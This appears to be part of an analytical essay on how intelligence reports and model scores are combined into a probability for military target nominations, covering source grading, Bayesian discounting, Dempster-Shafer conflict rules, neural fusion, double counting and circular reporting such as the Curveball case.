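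In practice, multiplication may lose less information than this example suggests. Nobody in the 1968 exercises used A4 or D2. If three-quarters of all reports are graded B2, most of the differences between sources are lost before any software processes the grades.

### Discounting an unreliable source

Another method uses the letter to weaken a report's likelihood ratio, which is known as discounting. Suppose that a case officer asks the informant in the compound example whether there are rockets inside, and he says yes. If he is reporting what he knows, he says yes at 80% of compounds that hold rockets and at 20% of those that do not. This gives the same ratio of 4 as before. But he reports what he knows only with probability r. Otherwise he answers at random, and says yes half the time. The two rates become:

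P(yes | rockets) = r × 0.8 + (1 − r) × 0.5

P(yes | no rockets) = r × 0.2 + (1 − r) × 0.5

If the analyst converts the informant's letter grade to r = 0.9, the rates are 0.77 and 0.23 and the ratio falls from 4 to about 3.3. With r = 0.5, the rates are 0.65 and 0.35 and the ratio is about 1.9. The other three pieces of evidence stay the same.

| Value of r | Likelihood ratio of the report | Probability of rockets |
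|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 53% |

Discounting is better than multiplying the two grades because a worthless source leaves the estimate where the other evidence put it, at 53%, instead of lowering it towards zero. But the code does not contain r, so somebody has to choose it. The captains' answers for a C ran from 0.40 to 0.80. They were estimating the chance that a report was true, which is not quite the same as r, but two analysts who used 0.40 and 0.80 for r would get 64% and 76% from the same evidence.

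The assumption that a bad source answers at random matters just as much, and it is wrong for an informant who wants the compound's owner dead. In the NATO definitions, the letter covers authenticity, trustworthiness and competence together, so a D may mean that the source is careless or that he lies. Suppose a source with r = 0.5 says the opposite of what he knows whenever he is not reporting honestly. Then he says yes equally often whether or not there are rockets, his report has a ratio of 1, and the probability is 53% instead of 67%. An analyst who knew why the source had a D could choose the right assumption, but the letter alone does not give the reason. Dempster-Shafer theory, a different system for combining evidence, also has a discounting rule, which moves the weight taken from a source to "unknown".

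### Why "cannot be judged" does not mean 50%

F and 6 are the grades most likely to change meaning when converted to numbers, because they record that the analyst had no basis for a judgement. Samet left them out of his probability tasks for this reason and told the captains that no number could be assigned to them. Programs often require a number anyway, and entering 50% because it looks neutral turns the absence of a judgement into an estimate of even odds.

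A probability of 50% is not neutral for a report graded 6. Before any evidence arrived, the analysts gave the compound a 10% chance of holding rockets. If they now enter 50% because the report's truth "cannot be judged", they raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. That is a likelihood ratio of 9, higher than any of the real evidence provided. If an analyst compares a report with other information and learns nothing, the comparison should have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probability unchanged.

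An analyst who reads an F as r = 0.5 gets 67%, as does one who considers every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a single report, the calculation therefore gives the same result for a source with a long, mediocre record and a source nobody knows. But the officer's next step should differ. The unknown source's true r could put the probability anywhere from 53% to 82%, and a few questions about how he knows what he claims might narrow this range a lot. The staff have already learned most of what there is to learn about the mediocre source's record.

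Icard concludes that professionals, too, seem to use F and 6 as neutral ratings, because in the experiments he reviews, the average probabilities for these grades fell between those for the favourable and unfavourable ones. Drafters of the cyber data format were also unsure how to convert a 6, and a message to an OASIS mailing list left open whether it should be undefined or zero. A zero would mean "certainly false" instead of "we don't know". The conversion table that the security company dogesec reproduces leaves the value out, which is the most accurate choice as long as the next program does not fill the gap with a default.

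### Weights learned from past cases

Software can also ignore the grades and learn how much weight to give each source. The developer collects past cases in which the right answer is known. The program combines the sources using trial weights, then adjusts the weights until its answers are as close as possible to the right ones. Each learned number is called a feature weight, and it sets how strongly the output responds to one input.

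Whether anyone can read such a weight as a judgement about a source depends on when the program merges the data. Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, prefer to make a separate prediction from each source and then combine the predictions. They write that merging the raw data at the start loses information about the individual sources and makes it difficult to infer how credible each one was.

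Learned weights have an advantage over lookup tables because they come from results, not from someone's idea of what "usually reliable" means. But a fixed weight describes an average over the training cases. Suppose half of a command's informants have r = 0.9 and half have r = 0.5, and the program learns one weight for human reports, equivalent to r = 0.7. It will give the compound a 73% chance of holding rockets whichever informant reported. The right figure is 79% for the good informants and 67% for the others, so 73% is wrong for every informant even though it may be right on average. A single weight for a drone camera has the same problem if the camera works well on clear days and badly in dust.

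Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how badly fixed weights can fail. They trained programs to recognise digits from a handwritten image paired with a spoken recording. They replaced many of the images for 1, 5 and 8 with images of other digits, and many of the recordings for 0, 6 and 7 with recordings of other digits. Programs with fixed weights were right about 99% of the time when the test contained no replacements, but only about 70% of the time when every test example of those six digits had one. Programs that chose new weights for each example stayed at 97% or above.

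A program that always relied on the same channel would fail on the three digits for which that channel was wrong, which would roughly account for the 30-point loss. The researchers found that a fixed-weight program did tend to treat one channel as inherently more reliable, and that it often attributed the error to the image when the recording was wrong.

These results probably overstate how well case-by-case weights would work on intelligence reports. The researchers had corrupted the same digits in the training data, so the programs could learn when to distrust each channel, and the paper acknowledges that the corruption was artificial and predefined. An informant whom an adversary recruited last week would leave no such pattern in the training data. On a harder test with photographs and depth images of rooms, the improvement at the highest level of corruption ranged from less than 1 to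 15 percentage points. The method also needs every source each time, which intelligence staff can seldom count on.

A later test found a smaller benefit. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of one language model as sources, prompted to act as experts in medicine, physics and computer science. A weighted average answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, whether the weights were fixed or set case by case. A different case-by-case method had slightly lower accuracy but the best calibration, meaning that its stated confidence was closest to how often it was right. Better calibration would help an approving officer decide how much to rely on "82%".

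### The case for a single calibrated number

The human grades set a low standard. Officers often let one half of a grade determine the other, disagree with their instructors about the number nearly half the time, and read the same C as anything from 0.40 to 0.80. A well-tested numerical estimate could easily be more accurate, and it would be much easier to check than a phrase like "usually reliable". If a staff gives 70% to each of 200 reports and only 90 turn out to be true, the staff was overconfident by 25 percentage points.

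Samet concluded that the Army should replace the two-part grade with one number, the probability that the report is true. The analyst would base it on the source's record, other reports and the situation. Of his 37 captains, 21 also wanted a single scale. Samet argued that numbers would reduce ambiguity, work across languages and go directly into computer models. But he warned of "formidable problems" in getting people to give numbers that match how often reports are true, and recommended training with feedback.

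That feedback would be hard to get for targeting. Staff would have to find out after each strike whether the compound had held rockets, and they would rarely learn this about compounds that nobody attacked. Samet's number would also reflect other reports, so a program that combined it with those reports would count them twice, as with the Admiralty 1. A likelihood ratio for each report would avoid the double counting if analysts could estimate it well.

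Even perfect calibration would not restore attribution. If 36% of all reports scored 0.36 turn out to be true, that score is perfectly calibrated, but it could still describe either a strange report from a trusted source or a familiar one from a poor source. Samet proposed keeping the source's record separately, mainly for managing collection and for reports where analysts know only who the source is. An approving officer who saw only the score would not see that record.

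OpenCTI, a program for tracking cyber threats, shows a source's reliability next to a confidence score from 0 to 100. The same layout in a target folder would let an officer see that one 36% score came from an A source and another from a D source. But if staff keep grading most reports B2, the officer will seldom learn much from the letter.

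## How rules for combining evidence can hide disagreement between sources

A single fused number can also hide disagreement between its sources. The four pieces of evidence about the walled compound have likelihood ratios of 6, 4, 5 and 1/3, and together they raise the probability of rockets from 10% to 82%. The ratio of 1/3 comes from an image that points to civilian use. Four sources that all mildly support the hypothesis, with a ratio of 2.5 each, would raise the probability from 10% to 81%. An approving officer who sees only the final probability cannot tell whether the sources disagreed.

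### Disagreement under Bayes' rule

Multiplying the ratios hides disagreement because a ratio of 1/3 cancels a ratio of 3. The combined estimate still takes the disagreement into account. The image lowered it from 93% to 82%, and if all four ratios are right and the errors are independent, 82% is the correct probability whichever way each source pointed. But disagreement is also evidence about whether the ratios are right. After the three supporting reports, analysts should expect to see washing lines and a swing about 23% of the time (0.93 × 0.2 + 0.07 × 0.6), so the image gives them little reason to doubt the other reports.

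Suppose instead that a drone films an empty storeroom through an open door. Analysts would expect such footage at 1% of rocket stores and 50% of other compounds, so its ratio is 1/50 and the probability of rockets falls to 21%. But after three supporting reports, they should have expected such footage only 4% of the time. A result that unlikely suggests a mistake in the inputs. Perhaps the phone call came from the compound next door. An officer who receives only "21%" will probably reject the nomination without learning that the staff's evidence for rockets may be good but concern a different building.

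The odds form of Bayes' rule loses this warning because P(E), the probability of receiving the evidence, cancels out. Software could save P(E) before it cancels, but analysts would have to interpret it carefully, since any sufficiently detailed description of a compound is improbable.

### Belief masses and Dempster's rule

Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has an explicit term for conflict between sources. Unlike a single probability, it also lets a source leave part of its support uncommitted.

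The analyst first lists the possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For the compound, these are "rockets" and "no rockets". A mass function then divides a total of 1 among the answers and sets of answers. Mass on a set supports the set as a whole, without favouring any answer in it. The analyst might represent the informant's report by putting 0.6 on "rockets" and 0.4 on "either". The 0.4 favours neither answer, so it does not mean a 40% chance that there are no rockets.

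Two figures follow from the masses. Belief in an answer counts only the mass that definitely supports it, and plausibility counts all the mass that is compatible with it:

Bel(X) = sum of m(Y) over all non-empty sets Y that lie inside X

Pl(X) = sum of m(Y) over all sets Y that overlap X

Based on the informant's report, "rockets" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, while "no rockets" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4.

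To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product goes into the conflict term K. The rule then divides the other products by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again:

K = sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs with nothing in common

m(X) = [sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs whose common part is X] / (1 − K)

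Suppose an analyst gives the image a mass of 0.5 on "no rockets" and 0.5 on "either".

| Informant | Image | In common | Product | After division by 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, 0.6 | No rockets, 0.5 | Nothing | 0.30 (= K) | |
| Rockets, 0.6 | Either, 0.5 | Rockets | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Either, 0.4 | No rockets, 0.5 | No rockets | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Either, 0.4 | Either, 0.5 | Either | 0.20 | 0.29 |

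Belief in "rockets" is now 0.43, and its plausibility is 0.71. A single uncertain source, contradicted by no other, could have produced the same three masses. Martin (2019) writes in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that the division hides the conflict. He recommends the rule only for reliable, independent sources that do not conflict strongly. The software could have shown the conflict by printing K, which was available before the division.

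### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis (A), concussion (B) or a brain tumour (C). The first doctor assigns 0.99 to A and 0.01 to C. The second assigns 0.99 to B and 0.01 to C.

| Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | In common | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
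| A, 0.99 | B, 0.99 | Nothing | 0.9801 |
| A, 0.99 | C, 0.01 | Nothing | 0.0099 |
| C, 0.01 | B, 0.99 | Nothing | 0.0099 |
| C, 0.01 | C, 0.01 | C | 0.0001 |

The first three products add up to K = 0.9999. The only product left is 0.0001 on C, and dividing it by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives exactly 1. Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, but the combined result is that the patient certainly has one.

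Ordinary probabilities have the same problem. Multiplying the doctors' figures for each condition gives 0.99 × 0 = 0 for A, 0 × 0.99 = 0 for B and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for C. When these are rescaled to add up to 1, the result for C is again 1. Bayes' rule gives the same result for two independent opinions if the three conditions were equally likely at the start. It can give a different result if they were not, as Dezert, Tchamova and Han point out in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, but here C comes out as certain for any starting probability above zero.

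The result depends entirely on each doctor giving a zero to the diagnosis he ruled out. If each moves 0.001 to that diagnosis from the one he favours, C falls from certain to about 5%, and A and B get about 48% each. A program that rounds a score of 0.0004 down to zero could do the reverse and make an unlikely conclusion certain.

### Whether the rule or the inputs are at fault

In 2005 Rolf Haenni argued that Zadeh had set the problem up badly, and *Zadeh Example*, a retired statistician's worked calculation for the R package dst, develops the point. A doctor who gives concussion a zero has ruled it out, and his colleague has ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are infallible, a tumour is the only possibility left and the rule is right. If either could be wrong, the inputs should reflect that. The calculation limits the first doctor to meningitis (A) or a tumour (C) and the second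 to concussion (B) or a tumour, and assumes that at least one of them is right. It puts 0.98 on "A or B", without dividing that figure between the two.

*DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that both sources can be equally reliable, and that correcting for reliability does not fix Dempster's rule if the conflict remains high.

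As a test, an analyst can discount each doctor by 10%, using the method that the previous section applied to the informant. Every mass shrinks to nine-tenths of its value, and the remaining 0.1 goes to "A, B or C". The first doctor now has 0.891 on A, 0.009 on C and 0.1 uncommitted, and the second has the same with B in place of A.

| Answer | How it arises | Product | After division by 0.1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
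| A | 0.891 × 0.1 | 0.0891 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.1 × 0.891 | 0.0891 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.01 |
| Uncommitted | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.05 |

K is still 0.81, but the result now shows the disagreement between the sources. A discount of 1% has almost the same effect, giving 0.49 each for A and B and about 0.015 for C. This supports Haenni's position, since the absurd answer appears only if the analyst treats both doctors as infallible, and few intelligence staffs would describe a source that way.

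In another of the critics' examples, conflict has no effect on the result. Suppose the first source puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on "A or B", while the second puts 0.8 on C and 0.1 on "A or B", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. K is 0.8, yet the combined masses are the same as the first source's. Dezert and colleagues show that this happens for any values in the same pattern, and *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* calls it the rule's "dictatorial power". But the first source has again given C zero, and if the analyst discounts that source by 10%, C gets 0.29.

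Dezert and colleagues also tried to settle the matter with electronics. Using a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1, they set up one circuit so that the currents through three lamps matched the first doctor's opinion, and a second circuit to match the other doctor's. With both switched on, the currents were in the proportions 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the average of the two opinions. They conclude that Dempster's rule conflicts with nature. This is weak evidence, because currents in such a circuit add up regardless of how opinions should be combined. Averaging also has a serious drawback, because a staff that used it would get no benefit from corroboration. If two independent sources each give "rockets" 80%, their average is still 80%, whereas multiplication gives 94%.

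Both sides of this argument accept that the combined figure can be badly wrong when K is high and somebody has overstated a source's certainty. For targeting, that matters more than which side is right. An officer who sees the figure without K cannot check for this problem.

### Where other rules put the conflict

Several researchers have proposed rules that start with the same products as Dempster's but do something else with the conflict. For Zadeh's example they give these results:

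| Rule | Mass on C | Where the 0.9999 of conflict goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | The division removes it |
| Smets | 0.0001 | To the empty set, meaning "none of the listed answers" |
| Yager | 0.0001 | To "A, B or C" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.9801 to "A or B", 0.0099 to "A or C", 0.0099 to "B or C" |

Philippe Smets left out the division, so the conflict remains in the result as mass on the empty set. He interpreted it as a sign that the sources disagree or that the true answer is missing from the list. For the compound, the informant and the image would leave 0.30 on the empty set, and an analyst might wonder whether the crates hold something other than rockets. But when somebody needs a probability to act on, the usual conversion, which Smets also proposed, divides by 1 minus the mass on the empty set. In Zadeh's example, it returns a 100% probability of a tumour. The officer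 therefore learns of the conflict only if the staff report it separately, before the conversion.

Ronald Yager's rule assigns the conflicting weight to the set of all possible answers, which treats disagreement as ignorance. This avoids the false certainty about C. But a result of 0.9999 on "A, B or C" looks almost the same whether two excellent sources contradicted each other or neither had anything to report. The officer should ask why the sources disagree in the first case, while the staff need to collect more in the second.

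The result can also depend on the order in which reports arrive. Suppose a third doctor puts 0.9 on A and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. If a program applies Yager's rule to the first two doctors and then adds the third, A ends with 0.90. If it combines the first and third and then adds the second, A ends with zero and 0.99 is uncommitted. The staff can prevent this by combining all the reports in one step, but they then have to start again whenever a new report comes in and keep every source's original masses, which would also help with attribution.

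Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule preserves the most detail because it moves each piece of conflict to the answers the sources were disputing, so a reader can see that the disagreement is between meningitis and concussion. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* describes this result as more informative than those of Smets and Yager. However, the answers are vaguer, and Martin notes that the program needs a lot of computer memory to track each partial conflict. The result also doesn't show which doctor held which view.

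This extra detail disappears when a question has only two possible answers, as the questions an approving officer faces usually do. The compound either holds rockets or it doesn't, so "rockets or no rockets" covers every possibility, and Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same result as Yager's. The informant and the image leave 0.30 on "rockets", 0.20 on "no rockets" and 0.50 on "either". Of that 0.50, 0.30 is conflict and 0.20 is real ignorance. To benefit from Dubois and Prade's rule, the staff would have to list more specific answers, such as rockets, pipes, farm equipment and an empty store.

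Another family of rules redistributes each portion of conflicting mass to the answers that caused the conflict, in proportion to their masses. One of these rules, PCR6, gives A and B just under 0.50 each in Zadeh's example. These figures show that the evidence is divided between two answers, but a single source that split its mass about equally between A and B could produce nearly the same result.

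### Measuring conflict

If the staff report conflict separately, they need a good measure of it, and K can be high even when sources agree. Suppose two sources each put 0.5 on "rockets" and 0.5 on "no rockets". Their opinions are identical, but K is 0.5, because the rule compares each half of one opinion with the opposite half of the other. The problem grows with the number of sources.

In *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013) combined five sources that held similar opinions and favoured the same answer, and Smets's rule put 0.93 on the empty set. When they added a sixth source that contradicted the others, the figure rose only to 0.99, so an officer watching it would have seen an alarm in both cases.

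Their remedy is to weight K by the largest distance between any two sources' masses. On the same data, the conflict figure is 0.11 for the five similar sources and rises to 0.56 when the dissenter is added. The combination rule uses the same distance to weight a mix of the results from Smets's and Dempster's rules. But the software has to compare every pair of sources, and the final figure does not show which source disagrees.

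The distance measure is also flawed, because it can be large when sources do not contradict each other. For example, it places an informant who is sure about the rockets far from a satellite image that shows only a roof. Martin therefore proposes multiplying the distance by a second factor, which is zero if everything one source supports lies inside everything the other supports. The table compares the three measures for the compound.

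| Two sources | K | Distance | Martin's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly between rockets and no rockets | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One certain of rockets, the other with no information | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| One certain of rockets, the other certain of none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The informant and the image, as above | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The combined measure gives sensible results in all four rows, but only with the stricter of Martin's two definitions of "inside". With the looser one, the informant and the image have a conflict of zero because both leave some mass on "either". Every discounted source does this, so the looser definition would give zero conflict between any two of them. Martin acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a measure. There is also no agreed level of conflict at which to reject a fused result, and *Infinite classes of counter-examples* calls the usual thresholds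 somewhat arbitrary.

Martin also suggests using conflict to estimate reliability when there is no track record, so that a source that disagrees with the rest gets less weight. This could be dangerous in targeting because, as Lefèvre and Elouedi point out, a source that disagrees with all the others may be a broken sensor, or may be the only one positioned to see past an obstacle. In the compound example, that source is the image. If the program discounted it completely because it disagreed, the probability of rockets shown to the officer would rise from 82% back to 93%.

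### Neural networks that combine sources

Neural networks usually have no conflict term unless developers build one in. In a typical design, one part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, later layers mix the lists, and a final step, softmax, converts the result into probabilities that add up to 1. An output of 50% for each of two answers may mean that both inputs were uninformative or that they contradicted each other. *Divide and Conquer* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfakes, makes this point about softmax and adds that averaging smooths over discrepancies. The Pentagon and Palantir do not appear to have published how Maven's models combine their inputs, so the evidence comes from civilian research.

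In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge a speaker's mood from words, voice and face. When all three agreed, the model was right 90–98% of the time, depending on the dataset. When the words suggested the wrong mood and the voice or face suggested the right one, it was right only 17–59% of the time. When the researchers removed the words from these conflict cases, the same model got 63–87% of them right, which shows that it could use the contrary evidence but overrode it when the words were present.

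They then tested whether the conflict could be detected from the model's internal state. They compared its state on the full input with its state on the words alone, and used the difference to pick out the conflict cases. On three of the four datasets, this scored 0.53–0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model for a separate answer from each kind of input and checking whether the answers differed worked much better, scoring up to 0.92. For a fused nomination, this suggests that a developer should run the model on each source alone and save those answers, because the combined state may hold little trace of the disagreement.

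Other studies have found the same tendency to follow one input:

- Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, gave models two pieces of contradictory evidence and counted how often the answer mentioned the contradiction. Models did so about 90% of the time when both pieces were of the same kind, such as two texts, but as little as 3% of the time when the evidence was split across kinds. Telling the models to report any conflict helped but did not close the gap.
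- *C³PO* (2026) tested ten models on questions that required them to combine text, images, audio and video. In 86–95% of the failures, the model had committed to one kind of input and ignored the others. On one type of question, where audio and video conflicted and nothing else could settle the matter, the models averaged 5.5%.

Many of these models are small or a few years old, and the newest commercial systems may well do better. In the mood tests, Wang and colleagues picked some clips because the words were misleading. A program that read only the words and reversed its answer got 94.4% of those clips right, so a high score on them does not prove that a model weighed all the evidence.

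How much harm this does depends on the kind of conflict. *To Fuse or to Drop?* (2026) separates benign conflicts from severe ones. In a benign conflict, one input is weak or ambiguous and the other can clarify it. In a severe conflict, one input is misleading, and forcing the two together may amplify the error. The swing in the yard is probably a benign conflict, since some rocket stores have swings. The film of the empty storeroom is a severe one, and it would be better for the software to stop and present two separate conclusions than to produce one score.

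Some developers do build a conflict term in. In what they call evidential networks, a separate network for each source produces masses for the possible answers and a remainder u for its uncertainty, and a version of Dempster's rule combines them. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the usual formula for the combined uncertainty, where M is the conflict:

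u = u₁ × u₂ / (1 − M)

Suppose one network puts 0.8 on "rockets", another puts 0.8 on "no rockets", and each has an uncertainty of 0.2. M is 0.64, and the combined uncertainty is 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11. The reported uncertainty has fallen by almost half even though the networks contradict each other. With this formula, it can never rise above that of either source. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that more confident opinions always reduce uncertainty, and *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) finds that existing methods often underestimate uncertainty when inputs conflict. In this example, a careful reader could still notice the conflict from the split between the two answers, 0.44 each, but not from a display that showed only u.

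Even a network that calculates the conflict between sources may leave it out of its output. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a source support a pair of answers when its evidence doesn't distinguish between them. If the text fits "neutral" or "fear" and the picture fits "surprise" or "fear", the method combines them into "fear". It had the highest accuracy on all eight datasets in the study. But it divides the combined support by 1 minus the conflict, converts the result to ordinary probabilities and defines uncertainty as 1 minus the largest of them, so the output doesn't show how much the sources disagreed.

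In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, Usama and Jung (2026) instead trained a network to use the conflict as a signal and send the cases with the most conflict to a person. Reviewing 20% of the cases this way caught 80% of the errors. If a targeting model did as well and was wrong about 100 of 1,000 nominations, staff who reviewed the 200 with the most conflict would find 80 of the errors and miss the 20 among the other 800. Recognising emotions is very different from recognising rocket stores, so these numbers show only what such a display might achieve.

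### What to show beside a fused score

To show disagreement, the software has to save each source's conclusion before it combines them. It can then show how strongly the evidence points each way, and how much the answer would change if the officer left out one source. Sidheekh and colleagues base their credibility score on this same change. They treat a large change as a sign of credibility, which may suit their image and sound data, but a lying informant could also change the answer a lot. Their score also measures only the size of the change, so it would not show that the image lowered the estimate while the other sources raised it.

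For the two cases at the start of this section, the comparison looks like this:

| | The compound | Four sources at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rockets | 82% | 81% |
| Combined ratio of the supporting evidence | 120 | 39 |
| Combined ratio of the opposing evidence | 1/3 | None |
| Probability without the strongest supporting source | 43% | 63% |
| Probability without the opposing source | 93% | Not applicable |

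An officer could read this in a few seconds and would know to ask for the image. The display should name the opposing source and link to the raw report, since "1/3" does not show that someone saw a child's swing. If the staff use Dempster-Shafer masses, they should report the conflict for each pair of sources, because the overall K rises with the number of sources and does not show which ones disagree. They should also record which rule they used and how much they discounted each source, because a program that has reduced the weight of a dissenting source will show very little conflict.

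None of this helps if people settle the disagreement before the reports reach the software. An imagery analyst who has already read the informant's report may describe the yard as "possible concealment" and leave out the swing. To prevent this, the staff would need to record each analyst's conclusion before that analyst sees the other sources' reports. Low conflict between reports also means little if they have a common origin.

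## Earlier target designations and model outputs used again as evidence

Reports that look separate have a common origin if they derive from the same observation. Intelligence staff call it circular reporting when a claim passes from one office through others and returns looking like confirmation. In targeting, the returning claim is often an earlier conclusion about the target rather than a raw report.

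### How an old conclusion returns

Suppose an analyst read the intercept about "the long ones" and entered the walled compound in the target database as a suspected rocket store. Based on the earlier figures, that label had a 40% chance of being right.

A later analyst may read an earlier target label as a fact, even if it is out of date, as it apparently was for the school in Minab. The label is in the same record as the building's coordinates, which are facts, and somebody may have dropped the word "suspected" from it. The analyst then lists the label as evidence in a new folder, next to the intercept that produced it.

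The label may also influence reports written by people who have seen it. A case officer who asks an informant what the owners keep "in the rocket store by the pump" has revealed the answer, and the informant may repeat it to please the officer or to get paid. The officer then files the informant's reply as a new report.

Finally, a model may use the label, or the intercept behind it, as an input when it scores the compound. Or its developers may have trained it on past designations, so that a high score means the compound resembles places that earlier analysts called rocket stores.

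These histories change the arithmetic a lot. If the program gave its high score because of the intercept, it would have done so whether or not the compound held rockets. For an analyst who already has the intercept, the ratio that matters is:

P(score | rockets, intercept) / P(score | no rockets, intercept)

This ratio is now 1 instead of 5. If the informant was repeating the earlier designation, his ratio falls from 4 to 1 for the same reason.

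| Origin of the evidence | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability of rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pieces are independent | 40 | 40 to 9 | 82% |
| The model score derives from the intercept | 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| The informant was also repeating the designation | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

The reports have the same wording in all three rows, and an approving officer would count three supporting sources and one opposing source each time. An adversary could create the same pattern by planting reports.

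Dependence can also be partial. If the program used the intercept together with the pattern of trucks at the gate, its ratio should be between 1 and 5, and a ratio of 2 would give 64%. An analyst can't choose the right figure without knowing the program's inputs, and even then a model may split credit arbitrarily between correlated inputs.

### Double counting in tracking networks

Engineers who combine position estimates from several radars or robots have the same problem, which they call double counting. Each device sends an estimate and its variance, which is the expected squared error. If two devices' errors are independent, the precisions of their estimates (1 divided by the variance) add, so two estimates with a variance of 1 combine into one with a variance of 0.5.

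*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that errors from different devices may not be independent, because the devices may share a source of noise, use the same map or prior, or pass on measurements that already include data from one another. Software that treats the errors as independent becomes overconfident.

*State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two connected robots take turns sending each other their current estimates, and each treats what it receives as new. If both start with independent estimates of precision 1, the receiving robot's precision after each message is 2, 3, 5, 8 and then 13. After five messages, one robot reports a variance of 1/13, although the two original measurements cannot justify a variance below 1/2. A targeting staff would do something similar if it reviewed the compound every few months, started from its last probability and multiplied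 by the same four ratios again. The probability would rise from 82% after the first review to 99.4% after the second without any new evidence.

Covariance intersection prevents this when nobody knows how the errors are related. Jeffrey Uhlmann's 1996 paper on the problem is among the early work that *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) cites. The method gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

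1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × [ω × x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) × x_B/P_B]

Here ω is a number from 0 to 1, and engineers usually choose the value that makes P smallest. For positions in two or three dimensions, matrices replace the variances. Because the weights add up to 1, data that both estimates share cannot count more than once. If neither device understates its own error, the combined variance will not understate the error either, however correlated the two errors are.

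The method reduces precision. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates with a variance of 1 combine into one that is still assigned a variance of 1, even if their errors are independent and it should be 0.5. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) also finds the method's error bound very conservative in one example and proposes a tighter estimate based on the worst possible correlation.

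Partial knowledge of which errors are shared reduces this loss of precision. In split covariance intersection, the user divides each estimate's variance into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared. If half of each variance is independent, the combined variance is 0.75.

An exact correction requires a record of what the estimates have in common. Suppose that the compound's four pieces of evidence are independent after all, and one analyst combines the intercept with the human report while another combines the intercept with the model score. Their ratios are 6 × 4 = 24 and 6 × 5 = 30, which give 73% and 77%. A third person who receives only these two conclusions could combine them in three ways:

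| Method | Combined ratio | Probability of rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the conclusions as independent | 24 × 30 = 720 | 99% |
| Weight them equally, as in covariance intersection | √(24 × 30) = 27 | 75% |
| Divide out the shared intercept | 24 × 30 / 6 = 120 | 93% |

Only the last figure is right. To calculate it, the third person has to know that both analysts used the intercept and what ratio they gave it. The cautious method avoids false certainty but also discards real corroboration.

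*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that, where possible, devices send each other the new information in a measurement, not their full updated estimates. For a targeting staff, this would mean circulating the new report instead of the revised probability. The book also recommends checking regularly whether actual errors match predicted errors. This is easier for a radar, which gets another measurement seconds later, than for a targeting staff.

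### Curveball and the Niger uranium reports

Official inquiries into the intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq documented two cases in which several reports from one origin came to look like broader evidence. Neither case concerned a target nomination.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons. They based this largely on their belief that Iraq had mobile facilities for making them. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traced that belief almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, distributed almost 100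 reports of his information.

The estimate attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources. Three other people had indeed mentioned such facilities, but each had provided only one report:

- One source took back his statements in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected his original report.
- The CIA and a foreign service had judged another source, whom an Iraqi exile group had introduced, to be a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002 but did not recall his report. Analysts started using it again in July, and it contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations in February 2003.
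- The Commission's public report gives few details about the remaining source but describes all three as problematic.

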